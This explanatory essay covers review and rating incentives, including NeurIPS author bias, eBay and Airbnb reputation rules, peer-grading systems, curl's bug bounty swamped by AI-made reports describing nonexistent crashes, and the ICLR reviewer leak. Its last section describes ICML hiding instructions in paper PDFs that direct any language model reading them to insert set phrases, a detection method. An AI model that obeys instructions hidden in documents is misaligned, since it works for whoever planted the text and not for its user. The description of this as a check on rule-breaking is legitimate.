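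Authors who have to act on a review may be less swayed by its length. Goldberg and colleagues couldn't test this, since authors had already read the original reviews. The result still means that an operator can't treat high ratings for long reviews as proof of careful work. It also affects comparisons between human and AI reviewers, because a language model can lengthen a review with very little computation. Goldberg and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which authors found GPT-4's reviews more helpful than some human ones. If GPT-4's reviews were padded or more positive about the papers, that alone could have raised the ratings.

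Third parties' ratings carry some information about accuracy. In a 1998 experiment that Goldberg and colleagues describe, researchers sent reviewers a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews. The editors tended to give somewhat higher ratings to reviewers who reported more of the flaws.

### How authors rate a rejection

In the wider study at NeurIPS, 7,740 authors, reviewers and meta-reviewers volunteered to rate nearly 10,000 of the conference's reviews. Authors gave much higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. The other evaluators' ratings were not strongly related to the recommendation.

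A favourable review might deserve its higher rating, so Goldberg and colleagues compared only reviews that seemed equally good. They looked for pairs of reviews of the same paper, rated by the same author, in which one recommended acceptance and the other rejection. The longer review could be at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. Each review also needed ratings from at least two people who weren't authors of the paper, and the two reviews' average scores from these people had to be within one point of each other.

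In the 418 pairs that met these conditions, authors rated the accepting review 1.406 points higher on average. This is close to the 1.4-point loss in the leniency model's example. On the conference's scale, a drop of this size would move a review from "very good" to somewhere between "good" and "fair".

Goldberg and colleagues also report an effect of 0.82, which is the share of pairs in which the author scored the accepting review higher, counting each tie as half. Without any bias it would be about 0.5. The corresponding figure for padding is 0.64, so a favourable verdict influenced authors considerably more than an extra 500 words influenced other evaluators.

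Authors also favoured reviews that recommended acceptance when they were asked narrower questions. On a five-point scale, they rated these reviews 1.28 points higher for the evidence behind their judgements, 1.12 points higher for understanding of the paper, and 0.97 points higher for coverage. Understanding is one of the things Kim and colleagues want authors to rate before they see a review's criticisms, and the 1.12-point gap is a good reason to ask at that stage.

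Even with the matching, some of the gap in authors' ratings may not be bias. An author may correctly give a rejecting review a low rating for a mistake that two outside readers missed. The rejecting reviews could also have been slightly worse, since the matching allowed outsiders' scores to differ by up to one point. But even if outsiders had scored every rejecting review a full point lower, about 0.4 points of the gap would remain.

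These authors had nothing to gain from giving a low rating, because it had no consequences for the reviewer and couldn't affect whether the conference accepted the paper. The bias therefore seems to come from disappointment or sincere disagreement rather than a plan to deter harsh reviews. Goldberg and colleagues point out that people might rate more carefully when ratings have consequences, but might also start to rate dishonestly. Participation was voluntary, so the authors who responded may differ from authors in general.

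Evaluators also often disagreed with each other. When two people rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better in around 30 per cent of cases, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. People reviewing the papers themselves at the 2016 conference disagreed at a similar rate, so reviewing the reviews adds another source of noise.

To separate the sources of this noise, Goldberg and colleagues modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the quality of the review, the evaluator's general strictness, and everything particular to that rating. They estimate that quality explains about 31 per cent of the variation in authors' scores and 34 per cent in meta-reviewers' scores. These figures may overstate how much the scores reflect review quality, because "quality" in the model is whatever evaluators tend to agree on, including a shared liking for long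 reviews.

### Hiding reviews until both sides have written

Unlike authors at NeurIPS, hosts and guests on the rental site Airbnb can punish each other, because they review each other. Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains that before 2014, the site published each review as soon as someone submitted it. Whoever wrote second could reward praise or retaliate for criticism. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) studied an experiment in which Airbnb kept this rule for some users and, for others, hid each side's review from the other until both had submitted reviews or two weeks had passed since checkout.

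Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, summarise what changed:

- Review rates rose, by about 2 per cent for guests and 10 per cent for hosts.
- Guests' average rating of hosts fell by 0.25 per cent.
- Reviews with negative text became more common, by 12 per cent for guests and 17 per cent for hosts.
- Guests gave 31 per cent fewer one-star ratings.

Holtz and Fradkin attribute the fall in one-star ratings to less retaliation, since a guest could no longer read a host's complaint and answer it with the lowest possible rating. Two-, three- and four-star ratings all became more common. Hiding the reviews thus seems to have encouraged moderate criticism while removing some of the most extreme ratings, which is why the average fell by only 0.25 per cent, or about a hundredth of a star.

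The rise in review rates is encouraging because blind feedback removes one reason to write a review, the hope of getting a good one in return. Airbnb's rule gave people another reason, because they were curious about what the other side had written and submitting their own review was the quickest way to find out.

Andrey Fradkin writes in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that he and his colleagues could detect no effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. More candid reviews should help guests choose better places, but the changes in ratings were small and may have made little difference to where anyone chose to stay. The researchers also had no independent measure of how good each stay was, like the one Duflo and colleagues had for pollution, so they had to infer greater honesty from the pattern of reviews.

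Another Airbnb experiment shows why harsher reviews aren't necessarily more accurate. The site offered a $25 coupon to half of a group of guests who still hadn't reviewed their host many days after a trip. According to Holtz and Fradkin, the offer raised review rates by 70 per cent and lowered the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. The coupon seemed to draw reviews from disappointed guests who would otherwise have stayed silent. Fradkin reports that matches between guests and listings nevertheless got worse, probably because the paid-for reviews were less closely related to quality than the voluntary ones.

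### Blind and one-sided ratings in the laboratory

Bolton and colleagues could measure accuracy directly because they created the market themselves. They had 192 students in Cologne trade for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for an item and the winner paid automatically. The seller then chose the item's quality, anywhere from worthless to perfect, and kept more money the lower the quality. The buyer and seller could each pay a small fee to give the other a positive, neutral or negative rating.

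Since buyers had no opportunity to cheat, a negative rating from a seller was clearly retaliation. It could also harm the buyer, because students took turns at both roles and a bad rating received as a buyer stayed on a student's record when they next became a seller.

Under the open rule, a trader who waited could see the other's rating and respond to it, which the blind rule prevented. A third rule kept the open ratings but let the buyer add a separate quality rating from 1 to 5 that the seller didn't see when deciding how to respond. The following table compares the three rules. A seller's score is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and high quality means at least 90 per cent of perfect.

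| | Open | Blind | Open plus one-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated the seller | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated the buyer | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Both changes made ratings a better guide to quality. Buyers were about eight percentage points more likely to leave a neutral or negative rating for goods of the same quality and price. Almost all of this extra criticism was of goods whose quality was between 40 and 99 per cent of perfect. Buyers praised perfect goods and criticised very poor ones under every rule, so the fear of retaliation mainly suppressed criticism of goods that buyers could plausibly have rated well or badly.

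Better information also improved trading. Under the open rule, students realized 47 per cent of the possible gains from trade. This rose by 27 per cent when buyers could add a one-sided score and by 16 per cent under the blind rule, though the second increase could have been chance. The blind rule also considerably reduced participation in rating, especially among sellers, who had little reason to pay for a rating that couldn't influence the buyer's.

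The two sides' ratings were still correlated at 0.41 under the blind rule. A seller who has delivered shoddy goods can guess what the buyer will write and retaliate in advance. An author with a weak paper could likewise retaliate against a reviewer before seeing the verdict.

Real sites had tried similar rules. RentACoder, where programmers bid for contracts, changed from open to blind ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Clients then received slightly more ratings, and programmers received fewer. The average rating didn't change significantly for either group. On MercadoLivre, a Brazilian marketplace with blind ratings, nearly 19 per cent of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4 per cent on eBay in the United States. Bolton and colleagues warn that Brazilian payment or postal services might explain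 some of that gap.

### eBay's one-sided ratings

Based on the experiment, eBay chose the one-sided score and introduced it in spring 2007. Buyers could still leave a public rating that the seller could answer, but they could now also score the seller from 1 to 5 on the item's description, communication, delivery time and shipping charges. Sellers saw only the average of these scores, and only after receiving at least ten, so they couldn't easily tell who had given a low score.

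The detailed scores varied much more than the public ratings. Most sellers in the sample had a perfect public record, but very few had a perfect average for the detailed scores. Some buyers evidently reported dissatisfaction to eBay that they kept from sellers. About 15 per cent of buyers whose detailed scores averaged 1, the lowest possible, still gave the seller a positive public rating, as did about 30 per cent of those whose scores averaged 2.

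Buyers had good reason for this caution. Sellers retaliated with a negative rating 46.8 per cent of the time when a buyer gave the lowest detailed scores and a negative public rating, but only 0.4 per cent of the time when the buyer gave the same detailed scores with a positive public rating.

Retaliatory ratings nevertheless occurred in less than 1.2 per cent of the sales in which both sides left a rating. Most buyers who feared retaliation avoided it by staying silent or waiting for the seller to rate first. An operator who counts only acts of retaliation could therefore wrongly conclude that it is too rare to matter, because reviewers' efforts to avoid it keep the count low. eBay changed its rules again in 2008.

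### The bias compared with the extra effort

A reward based on authors' ratings can increase effort, but at NeurIPS it would have rewarded leniency much more than good reviewing. In Goldberg and colleagues' model, review quality has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so recommending acceptance raises an author's rating as much as improving the review by about 1.8 standard deviations. Under the model's assumption that quality is normally distributed, a review that recommends rejection would have to be better than about 97 per cent of reviews to get the same rating from an author as an average review that recommends acceptance.

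The gains in the physics course were modest by comparison, at 31 per cent more words and 10 per cent more criticisms. Students didn't become lenient, perhaps because authors in the course rated nearly every reviewer highly, so an honest critic had little to lose, and because only a small part of the course grade depended on reviewing. A conference badge that helps reviewers get jobs might tempt them much more strongly to be lenient, particularly if authors' ratings vary as widely as they did at NeurIPS.

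Hiding ratings until both sides have finished makes it harder to retaliate against criticism, but it wouldn't remove the bias found at NeurIPS, where authors gave unfavourable reviews lower ratings even though they had no strategic reason to. Using other reviewers or meta-reviewers as raters would avoid most of that bias, since their ratings weren't strongly related to the review's verdict. However, they are still easily impressed by padding, and an operator would have to find time for them to read each review.

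eBay's solution was to give critics a channel that the reviewed party couldn't answer. A conference can do something similar by letting referees send confidential comments to the meta-reviewer. This suits a reviewer who fears a low rating, but eBay's buyers show the likely cost. If the reviewer tells the meta-reviewer about a serious flaw and sends the author a milder version, the conference makes a better decision and the author may never learn what was wrong.

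## Records from marketplaces, classrooms and public critique schemes

In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. A year earlier, it had let buyers give sellers a score that sellers couldn't answer. Records of a change like this cover several years, long enough for people to learn the rule and adapt to it. But eBay changed the rule for everyone at once, so nobody can be sure what would have happened without the change. Traders also chose whether to rate and whether to stay on the site. Similar doubts apply to records from classrooms and public critique schemes.

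### eBay removes the threat

eBay explained that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback". According to its own data, sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did.

In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used records of about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009 to test whether sellers treated buyers better after eBay's rule took effect. Public ratings couldn't answer this, because eBay intended the rule to change what buyers wrote there. They instead used the detailed scores from 1 to 5, which buyers could already give safely before the rule, so a rise would probably mean better service.

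The average detailed score rose from 4.706 to 4.764. Scores were so tightly bunched that this rise would move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been in the lower half gained 0.090 points, and those in the upper half gained 0.032. Scores had shown almost no upward trend before the change.

By contrast, the share of positive public ratings for users who mostly sold fell by about 0.7 percentage points immediately after the change and then recovered. For users who mostly bought, it stayed the same. Klein and colleagues think that buyers were finally complaining about sales made under the old rule, and that sellers responded by improving. Many of the improvements would have been easy to make. In 470 negative comments from before the change, 43 per cent of buyers complained about poor communication and 11.5 per cent about slow shipping.

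Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from sellers behaving better. Klein and colleagues found that sellers were no more likely to leave the site after the change. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) studied the same change and attribute 49 to 77 per cent of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or losing market share. Different samples may explain part of the disagreement. Klein and colleagues followed sellers who were active in five product categories in May 2007. Their sample over-represented large professional sellers and had no detailed scores for sellers who received fewer than ten in a year, so small, bad sellers may have left without appearing in their figures.

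Klein and colleagues also had no similar market without the rule change for comparison. Around the same time, eBay introduced discounts for large sellers and changed how it displayed listings, and the economy was weakening. The researchers examined whether these changes explained the rise in scores and thought it unlikely. The timing supports their view, since scores began to rise as soon as the rule changed.

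eBay has since started to count some buyers' silence as praise. eBay's *Updates to Feedback* explains that, from the end of April 2025, British sellers receive an automatic positive rating seven days after an on-time, tracked delivery if the buyer has neither left a rating nor reported a problem. Steiner (2026), in *eBay Automated Feedback Gives Amazon Sellers Ideas*, describes the same policy in the United States from September 2025. The automatic ratings carry a label, and a buyer's own rating replaces them, but they count towards the seller's score.

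Dellarocas and Wood had recommended almost the opposite, that eBay publish the number of buyers who left no feedback. Their estimate of how many of those buyers were dissatisfied comes from coin auctions two decades ago and may be wrong for today's buyers. Still, a parcel that arrives on time can contain something that doesn't match its description.

### Ratings that drift upwards

Ratings can also become less informative when nobody can retaliate. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming. Like Airbnb, the site prevents retaliatory ratings by hiding each side's rating from the other at first. The share of workers receiving five stars still rose from 33 to 85 per cent in six years. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces for which the researchers had data.

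Ratings might have risen because the workers improved, so Filippas and colleagues examined employers' written comments. They trained a statistical model to predict star ratings from comments written during a short early period, then applied it to later comments. The predicted ratings rose much less than the real ones. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers attribute more than half of the rise in ratings to falling standards. An earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put this share at 35 to 45 per cent or more. The estimate therefore depends on the method, but both versions found a large effect.

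For ten months the site also asked employers for a private rating, which it showed to neither the worker nor future employers. During this time, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 per cent gave four or more stars in public.

The site then began to publish each worker's average private rating, combining ratings in batches so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which. Ratings started to rise immediately, though the tone of the written comments barely changed. The site didn't choose the date at random, so better work could have caused the rise, but it should have made the comments warmer too. Since employers had little to fear from workers who couldn't identify them, Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers were reluctant to harm a worker's prospects.

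This reluctance can push ratings up year after year. Four stars was a good rating in early 2007, when the average was 3.7, but it puts other employers off once nearly everyone has five. An employer who means no harm therefore gives five, which raises the average further. If an operator attached badges or penalties to back-evaluations, authors who don't want to damage a reviewer's career would probably inflate their ratings too. Weak reviewers would then be hard to identify, and harsh ones would still be punished.

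### How two classroom systems grade reviewers

Peerceptiv, a commercial peer-review website for schools and universities, grew out of a research system called SWoRD. Cho, Schunn and Wilson, in *Validity and Reliability of Scaffolded Peer Assessment of Writing*, describe how SWoRD calculated a student's reviewing grade:

1. Each student typically reviews five or six classmates' drafts. For each of three aspects, the student has to write a comment before giving a rating from 1 to 7.
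2. The program treats the average rating of a draft as the correct one.
3. It checks whether each reviewer put the drafts in the same order as the averages, rated too high or too low overall, and spread the ratings too widely or too narrowly. These three checks make up the consistency grade.
4. The author's grade for the draft is an average of the ratings, with more weight for consistent reviewers.
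5. After submitting a revised draft, authors rate the helpfulness of each review from 1 to 7.
6. Consistency and helpfulness each count for half of the reviewing grade.

Peerceptiv now calls the first half "accuracy" and grades it on a curve against the class. A student who gives everything the same high score loses marks for accuracy if classmates didn't do the same. Peerceptiv advises students with low accuracy to "try to rate like your instructor", although according to its guide, low grades come mainly from differing from peers. Authors rate helpfulness from 1 to 5.

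A reviewer who is the only one to notice a serious mistake does badly under these rules. Suppose four students give a lab report 6 and a fifth, who has noticed an error in the data analysis, gives it 2. The average is 5.2, so the fifth student's rating is 3.2 points from the average, while the others are only 0.8 away. If this happens often, SWoRD also gives the fifth student's ratings less weight, which raises the grades of flawed reports further.

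The average rating is usually a sensible reference, however. Cho and colleagues studied 708 students in 16 courses. In five of the courses, an instructor or expert also rated the papers. They concluded that the combined ratings of at least four students were about as valid as an instructor's. The average had a reliability of 0.78 with six reviewers per paper and 0.55 with three or four, where 1 means no noise. Every course used the same incentives, so the study can't show how much the consistency grade contributed.

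CrowdGrader, another classroom system, gives reviewing a smaller share of the grade. By default, 75 per cent depends on the student's own work, 15 per cent on the accuracy of their grading and 10 per cent on how helpful authors found the student's reviews. The program measures accuracy against the instructor's grade if there is one and against other students' grades if not. Authors rate each review from one star ("factually wrong; bogus") to five.

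De Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2023), in *Dynamics of Peer Grading*, analysed 288 CrowdGrader assignments with 113,169 reviews. Authors who rated a review gave it one or two stars 44 per cent of the time when its grade was more than 20 per cent below the consensus, and 6 per cent of the time when its grade was more than 20 per cent above. The researchers attribute the 38-percentage-point difference to tit-for-tat, but some of it is probably sincere disagreement, since authors have more reason to look for mistakes in a review that gives them a low grade.

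CrowdGrader discards low ratings that authors give critics in response to below-average grades. This protects careless critics as well as honest ones, so the careless ones have to be identified by their accuracy grades, which works only if the reference used to calculate those grades is correct.

### Hard work and shared mistakes

De Alfaro and Shavlovsky also asked whether grading errors come from careless students or from work that is hard to grade. Students caused about two-thirds of the average error. Students who did badly on the assignment were somewhat less accurate as reviewers, but time spent on a review made little difference.

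The pattern was different for large errors. CrowdGrader assigns work to reviewers at random, so if large errors cluster on certain pieces of work, something about that work is probably responsible. The researchers calculated how much one large error reveals about whether another review of the same work, or by the same student, also has one. On their scale, 0 means that it reveals nothing and 1 that it settles the matter. For errors of more than 20 per cent of the grading range, the results were:

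| Reference | Reviews of the same work | Reviews by the same student |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor's grade | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Other students' average | 0.020 | 0.019 |

De Alfaro and Shavlovsky measured students' grading errors against instructors' grades and found that large errors were about five times as closely tied to the work being graded as to the student grading it. The difference disappeared when they instead used the average of the students' grades, leaving out the highest and lowest. They explain that when an instructor disagrees with everyone who graded a piece of work, all those grades count as errors. A mistake that all the students make also shifts their average, so comparing their grades with that average can't reveal it.

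An accuracy grade based on other students' opinions would therefore reward students for sharing the same mistake on the hardest work, where a good critique matters most. The evidence for this is limited to the 19 assignments in which instructors graded at least 30 per cent of the work, and 15 of those were in computer science. All the figures in the table are also small, so most large errors remain hard to predict. When an instructor disagrees with all the students, the instructor may be wrong.

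Using each student's record to correct for their habits as a reviewer had virtually no benefit on CrowdGrader, although a method of this kind had reduced errors by about 30 per cent in large open online courses. CrowdGrader instead lets students decline a limited number of submissions they can't judge, and discuss a submission anonymously with its author. These options help a student who can't open a file or run a program more than a larger reward for accuracy would.

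### Lenient teachers and student evaluations

Teachers face the bargain in the leniency model whenever a university uses student evaluations to decide on pay or promotion, because they grade the students who rate them. In "Grades and Student Evaluations of Teachers" (1999), Anthony Krautmann and William Sander estimated that when a class's average expected grade rises by one point, such as from a B to an A, the teacher's evaluation rises by 0.34 to 0.56 points. At that rate, a teacher who raised every grade by a third of a letter would gain 0.11 to 0.19 points.

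Good teaching can raise both grades and evaluations, so a correlation between them doesn't prove that lenient grading improves evaluations. Krautmann and Sander adjusted for this statistically, but a 1972 experiment by David Holmes is more direct. Some students who had earned and expected an A or a B received a lower grade. They then rated the instructor worse, even on aspects of teaching unrelated to grading. Their anger may have been justified, since the grades were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that disappointment over a grade affects other ratings, but not how students react to a harsh grade they deserve.

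Students may also be poor judges of what will help them later. Scott Carrell and James West (2010) used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exams. Professors whose students did well in the current course received better evaluations, but those students tended to do worse in later, more advanced courses. Authors who rate a critique as soon as they receive it could make the same mistake by preferring advice that fixes the current draft to criticism that would improve their next one.

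### Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the scheme's original title. A program predicts each rating as

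μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

Here μ is the average rating, i(rater) is how generous the rater is, and i(note) is how helpful the note is to people in general. The f values are positions on a scale, often a political one, that the program infers from who rates what. Their product is high when a rater and a note lean the same way, so it accounts for praise that comes from shared views. Only the remaining praise raises i(note), which must reach about 0.40 for the note to appear.

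X also scores the raters by agreement. New volunteers can only rate notes until they have five points, after which they can write them. Raters gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status, helpful or not helpful, and lose points when they contradict it. The final calculation leaves out raters who match the outcome less than about two-thirds of the time. Only ratings made before a note has a status count, so nobody can earn points by copying the result.

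Political minorities fare better under this reward than they would under a comparison with the majority. Notes that please only one side usually never receive a status, and ratings of those notes don't affect anyone's score. People who disagree with both sides fare worse. An epidemiologist might notice a mistake in a note about vaccines that readers of all political views find convincing. Her rating counts against her, and X may eventually stop counting her ratings if this keeps happening. She could protect her score by rating only notes with an obvious outcome, but then the scheme would lose her expertise where it is most useful.

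Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes. They can't rate notes, so volunteers still decide which ones appear. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Haiwen Li and colleagues propose using volunteers' ratings to train the AI writers. They also warn that this could produce notes that are persuasive but inaccurate, and that too many AI notes could overwhelm the volunteers. If an AI writer's notes often appear in public, varied readers find them helpful, but someone would still have to check the facts separately.

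### curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report security holes in software. The software's owner decides which reports deserve payment, so the criticised party judges the critique, as in a back-evaluation. This works fairly well because owners want to hear about real holes before attackers find them, and they can often test a claim by following the reporter's steps.

curl, a free program for transferring data, has billions of installations. Its bounty began in April 2019, according to LWN, a news site for free-software developers. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that it had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, or at least $1,150 for each one on average.

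Language models made reports far quicker to write. At an average payment of $1,150, a report with a 1 per cent chance of success is worth $11.50 to its sender, which is too little for two days' work but a good return on five minutes with a chatbot. The sender also has a reason to exaggerate, since serious flaws earn more. LWN quotes the complaint that "every report is labeled critical". The maintainers of curl then have to check the claims. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg showed a report that named a function that didn't exist and described a crash that never happened.

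He first tried to discourage bad reports while keeping the bounty. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) describes how curl received seven reports in 16 hours in January 2026, which brought the year's total to 20. Some identified ordinary bugs, but none identified a vulnerability.

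The project stopped paying bounties at the end of that month. According to its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Stenberg hoped that people would keep reporting real vulnerabilities without payment.

Good reporters kept writing to curl after the bounty ended, in greater numbers than Stenberg could easily handle. He dates the start of what he calls "high quality chaos" to about March 2026. By October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), he described AI-assisted reports as typically accurate, though much too wordy. AI tools were improving quickly over the same period, so the end of the bounty may not explain the better reports. The records do show that money wasn't the only thing motivating good reporters, but we can't tell from them whether the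 bounty would still attract invented faults if curl brought it back.

The better reports have brought different problems. Someone can find a real bug but wrongly report it as a vulnerability. Stenberg finds AI much better at spotting bugs than at judging whether they matter for security. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same flaw. Assessing a report takes hours or days, and good reports take longer than bad ones because maintainers can't dismiss them quickly.

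In November 2026 curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, which the project had asked to join. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service rated one medium severity and the other 44 low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately. Unlike the bounty hunters who called everything critical, Anthropic could not earn money from curl by exaggerating. But even at four hours each, the 45 claims would take one person 180 hours to assess, more than a month of full-time work.

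## Incidents, rules and surveys at AI research conferences

AI conferences also receive more work than their reviewers can comfortably assess. Kim, Deng and colleagues report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. To find enough reviewers, ICML normally requires each paper to name one qualified author as a "reciprocal reviewer", and it requires most people with four or more papers to review or help run the process. ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers.

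Reviewers judge their competitors' papers while those competitors may be judging theirs. The limited number of places gives them little reason to be harsh. ICML accepted 6,552 papers, and even if it had fixed that number in advance, getting one more paper rejected would have freed only one place for about 18,000 other papers. A reviewer has more to gain from delaying a rival who works on the same problem, or from exchanging favours with an author who may be reviewing the reviewer's own paper. Anonymity makes both favours and reprisals harder.

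### The ICLR 2026 leak

On 27 November 2025, while authors and reviewers were still discussing papers, the organizers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of anonymous reviewers. OpenReview fixed it in about an hour. By then someone had copied the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 papers, 45 per cent of the conference's total, and the list was circulating online. By the next morning, ICLR had found that one person had named the reviewers of 600 papers in public comments on those papers.

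ICLR soon heard of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. It also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. According to some reports, people may have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, so the pressure could have started more than two weeks before the organizers knew about the bug.

ICLR's organizers froze the discussion and reset all reviews and scores to what they were before it began. They also gave each paper a new area chair, so that anyone with the leaked list would no longer know whom to approach. The new chairs read the original reviews and the discussion so far, and judged how it would probably have ended. The organizers decided against starting again with new reviewers, which would have been simpler, because they thought the extra work would be unreasonable. They banned the person who had spread the names and rejected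 the papers of members who had colluded or made threats.

The leak shows that some people will pressure reviewers whose identities they learn, at least while scores can still change. Much of this pressure was meant to change a verdict, whereas eBay sellers who retaliated were usually responding to a rating they had already received. ICLR traced many cases to people outside its community, so the pressure didn't all come from the people being reviewed.

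The same bug affected a reviewing service for conferences on language technology, but much less severely. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) says that reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews by then, so the leak could have influenced only a few late ones. For nine papers, the service still replaced the chairs whose names had leaked, partly to protect them from retaliation for a negative decision. It had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names.

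We can't infer from the ICLR incident how often reviewers give in to threats or bribes. Scores often rise during discussion because authors have answered objections, so a rise after the leak doesn't prove that anyone applied pressure. Comparing the papers on the leaked list with the rest wouldn't settle the question either, because other people may have used the bug earlier to look up different papers, and reviewers who weren't on the list may have been frightened too. Organizers also hear about threats and bribes only if someone reports them, and a reviewer who accepts a bribe has good reason to keep quiet.

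Resetting the scores erased changes that reviewers had made honestly as well as any they had made under pressure, although the new chairs could still read the discussion. ICLR later found that acceptance was related to reviewers' opinions much as it had been in earlier years, and took this as a sign that its response had worked. The new chairs seem to have used reviews much as their predecessors did, but individual papers could still have been wrongly accepted or rejected without changing the overall pattern.

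### Identifying a reviewer from the text

Anonymity can also fail without a leak. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tested whether a program could match an anonymous review to a paper the reviewer had written. They used signed reviews from the publishing platform F1000, so they knew the right answers. They removed the names and compared each of 298 reviews with a group of papers from the same broad field, typically about 414. They also used the replies that the papers' authors had written to their own reviewers.

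The program looked for shared technical vocabulary and stylistic habits such as punctuation and the use of small words. A language model then compared the review with the 20 most likely papers. A correct match narrows the search to that paper's authors. The standard version ranked the right paper first for 34.6 per cent of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4 per cent. Random guessing would have achieved 0.5 and 5.3 per cent. With a stronger language model, GPT-6 Astra, the program ranked the right paper first for 56.4 per cent of reviews and cost about 48 cents per review.

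Reviewers can't fully hide their identity by having an AI rewrite their reviews. When Wang and Luo had a model paraphrase the reviews in neutral academic English, the program still placed the right paper in the top ten 49.7 per cent of the time. The paraphrasing hid much of the style but left the technical content almost unchanged. An objection that only a few specialists would think of may therefore reveal more about its writer than a routine request for another experiment. Reviewers who fear being identified would then have a reason to leave out some of their most useful comments.

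The program would probably be less accurate at a large conference, because it would have to search thousands of papers and because authors usually reply to reviews as a team. Someone could use the program to influence a decision only if the conference published both papers and reviews before deciding, as ICLR does.

### What reviewers say they fear

In August and September 2025, before the leak, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) ran a survey for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*. ICLR's organizers sent it to that year's authors, reviewers and organizers, and 2,385 people completed it. About 2,040 of them, all with experience as reviewers, responded to a statement about conferences that might publish their reviews: "I am afraid that I can be de-anonymized as a reviewer." About 35 per cent agreed and 45 per cent disagreed, with no clear difference between junior and senior researchers.

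Most reviewers said they were equally critical whether or not a conference might publish their reviews. About 12 per cent said they became more critical, and 6 per cent said less. But among those who strongly agreed that they feared being identified, 26 per cent became less critical and 17 per cent more. Some respondents also softened their reviews to avoid public arguments, and others did so because they worried that harsh comments would follow a rejected paper to its next conference.

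The survey answers are self-reported, and the leak may have made people more fearful since. The sample came from people who had taken part in ICLR, which publishes all its reviews, so it probably leaves out some of the most worried researchers, who may avoid such conferences.

Publishing reviews may also encourage reviewers to write better ones. About half of the respondents said it gave them more incentive to write a good review, and 15 per cent disagreed. Rao and colleagues then used AI to assess 4,244 published reviews. Reviews from ICLR 2023 were about 6.5 per cent more correct than those from NeurIPS 2022, which by default publishes only the reviews of accepted papers. The difference is small and might come from something else about the two conferences.

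In their final comments, 40 respondents asked for reviewers to be more accountable, and 61 suggested naming all reviewers, or at least the worst rule-breakers. Naming everyone would let good reviewers build a public reputation, but it would give the information that leaked at ICLR to anyone who wanted to threaten or bribe a reviewer.

### Free registration and rejected papers

ICML responded to the leak partly by increasing its rewards for reviewers. In December 2025, its *To Our Reviewers* announced that many more people would receive free conference registration for excellent reviews. The organizers later offered this to the top 25 per cent of reviewers, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*.

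Area chairs rated the reviewers of the papers they handled. ICML told them the ratings would help identify outstanding reviewers and those who repeatedly neglected their duties. It didn't explain in these instructions how it would choose the top quarter, and it expected the vast majority of reviewers simply to "meet expectations". If most ratings were the same, small differences could have decided who received a free place.

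Ratings from area chairs probably reward leniency less than ratings from authors would, but they may still encourage long reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues found that each extra 1,000 characters was associated with a 0.20-point higher rating from area chairs, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5 adjusted for each chair's strictness. The longer reviews may have been more thorough, but padding alone raised ratings at NeurIPS.

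ICML combined the reward with a severe penalty for breaking its rules on language models. A strict rule banned reviewers from using the models at all, while a permissive rule let them use the models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. Apart from some reviewers whom area chairs invited later, ICML assigned the strict rule only to those who had preferred it or had said that either was acceptable.

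To catch people who broke the strict rule, the organizers hid instructions in each paper's PDF for any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. A person also checked every match. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

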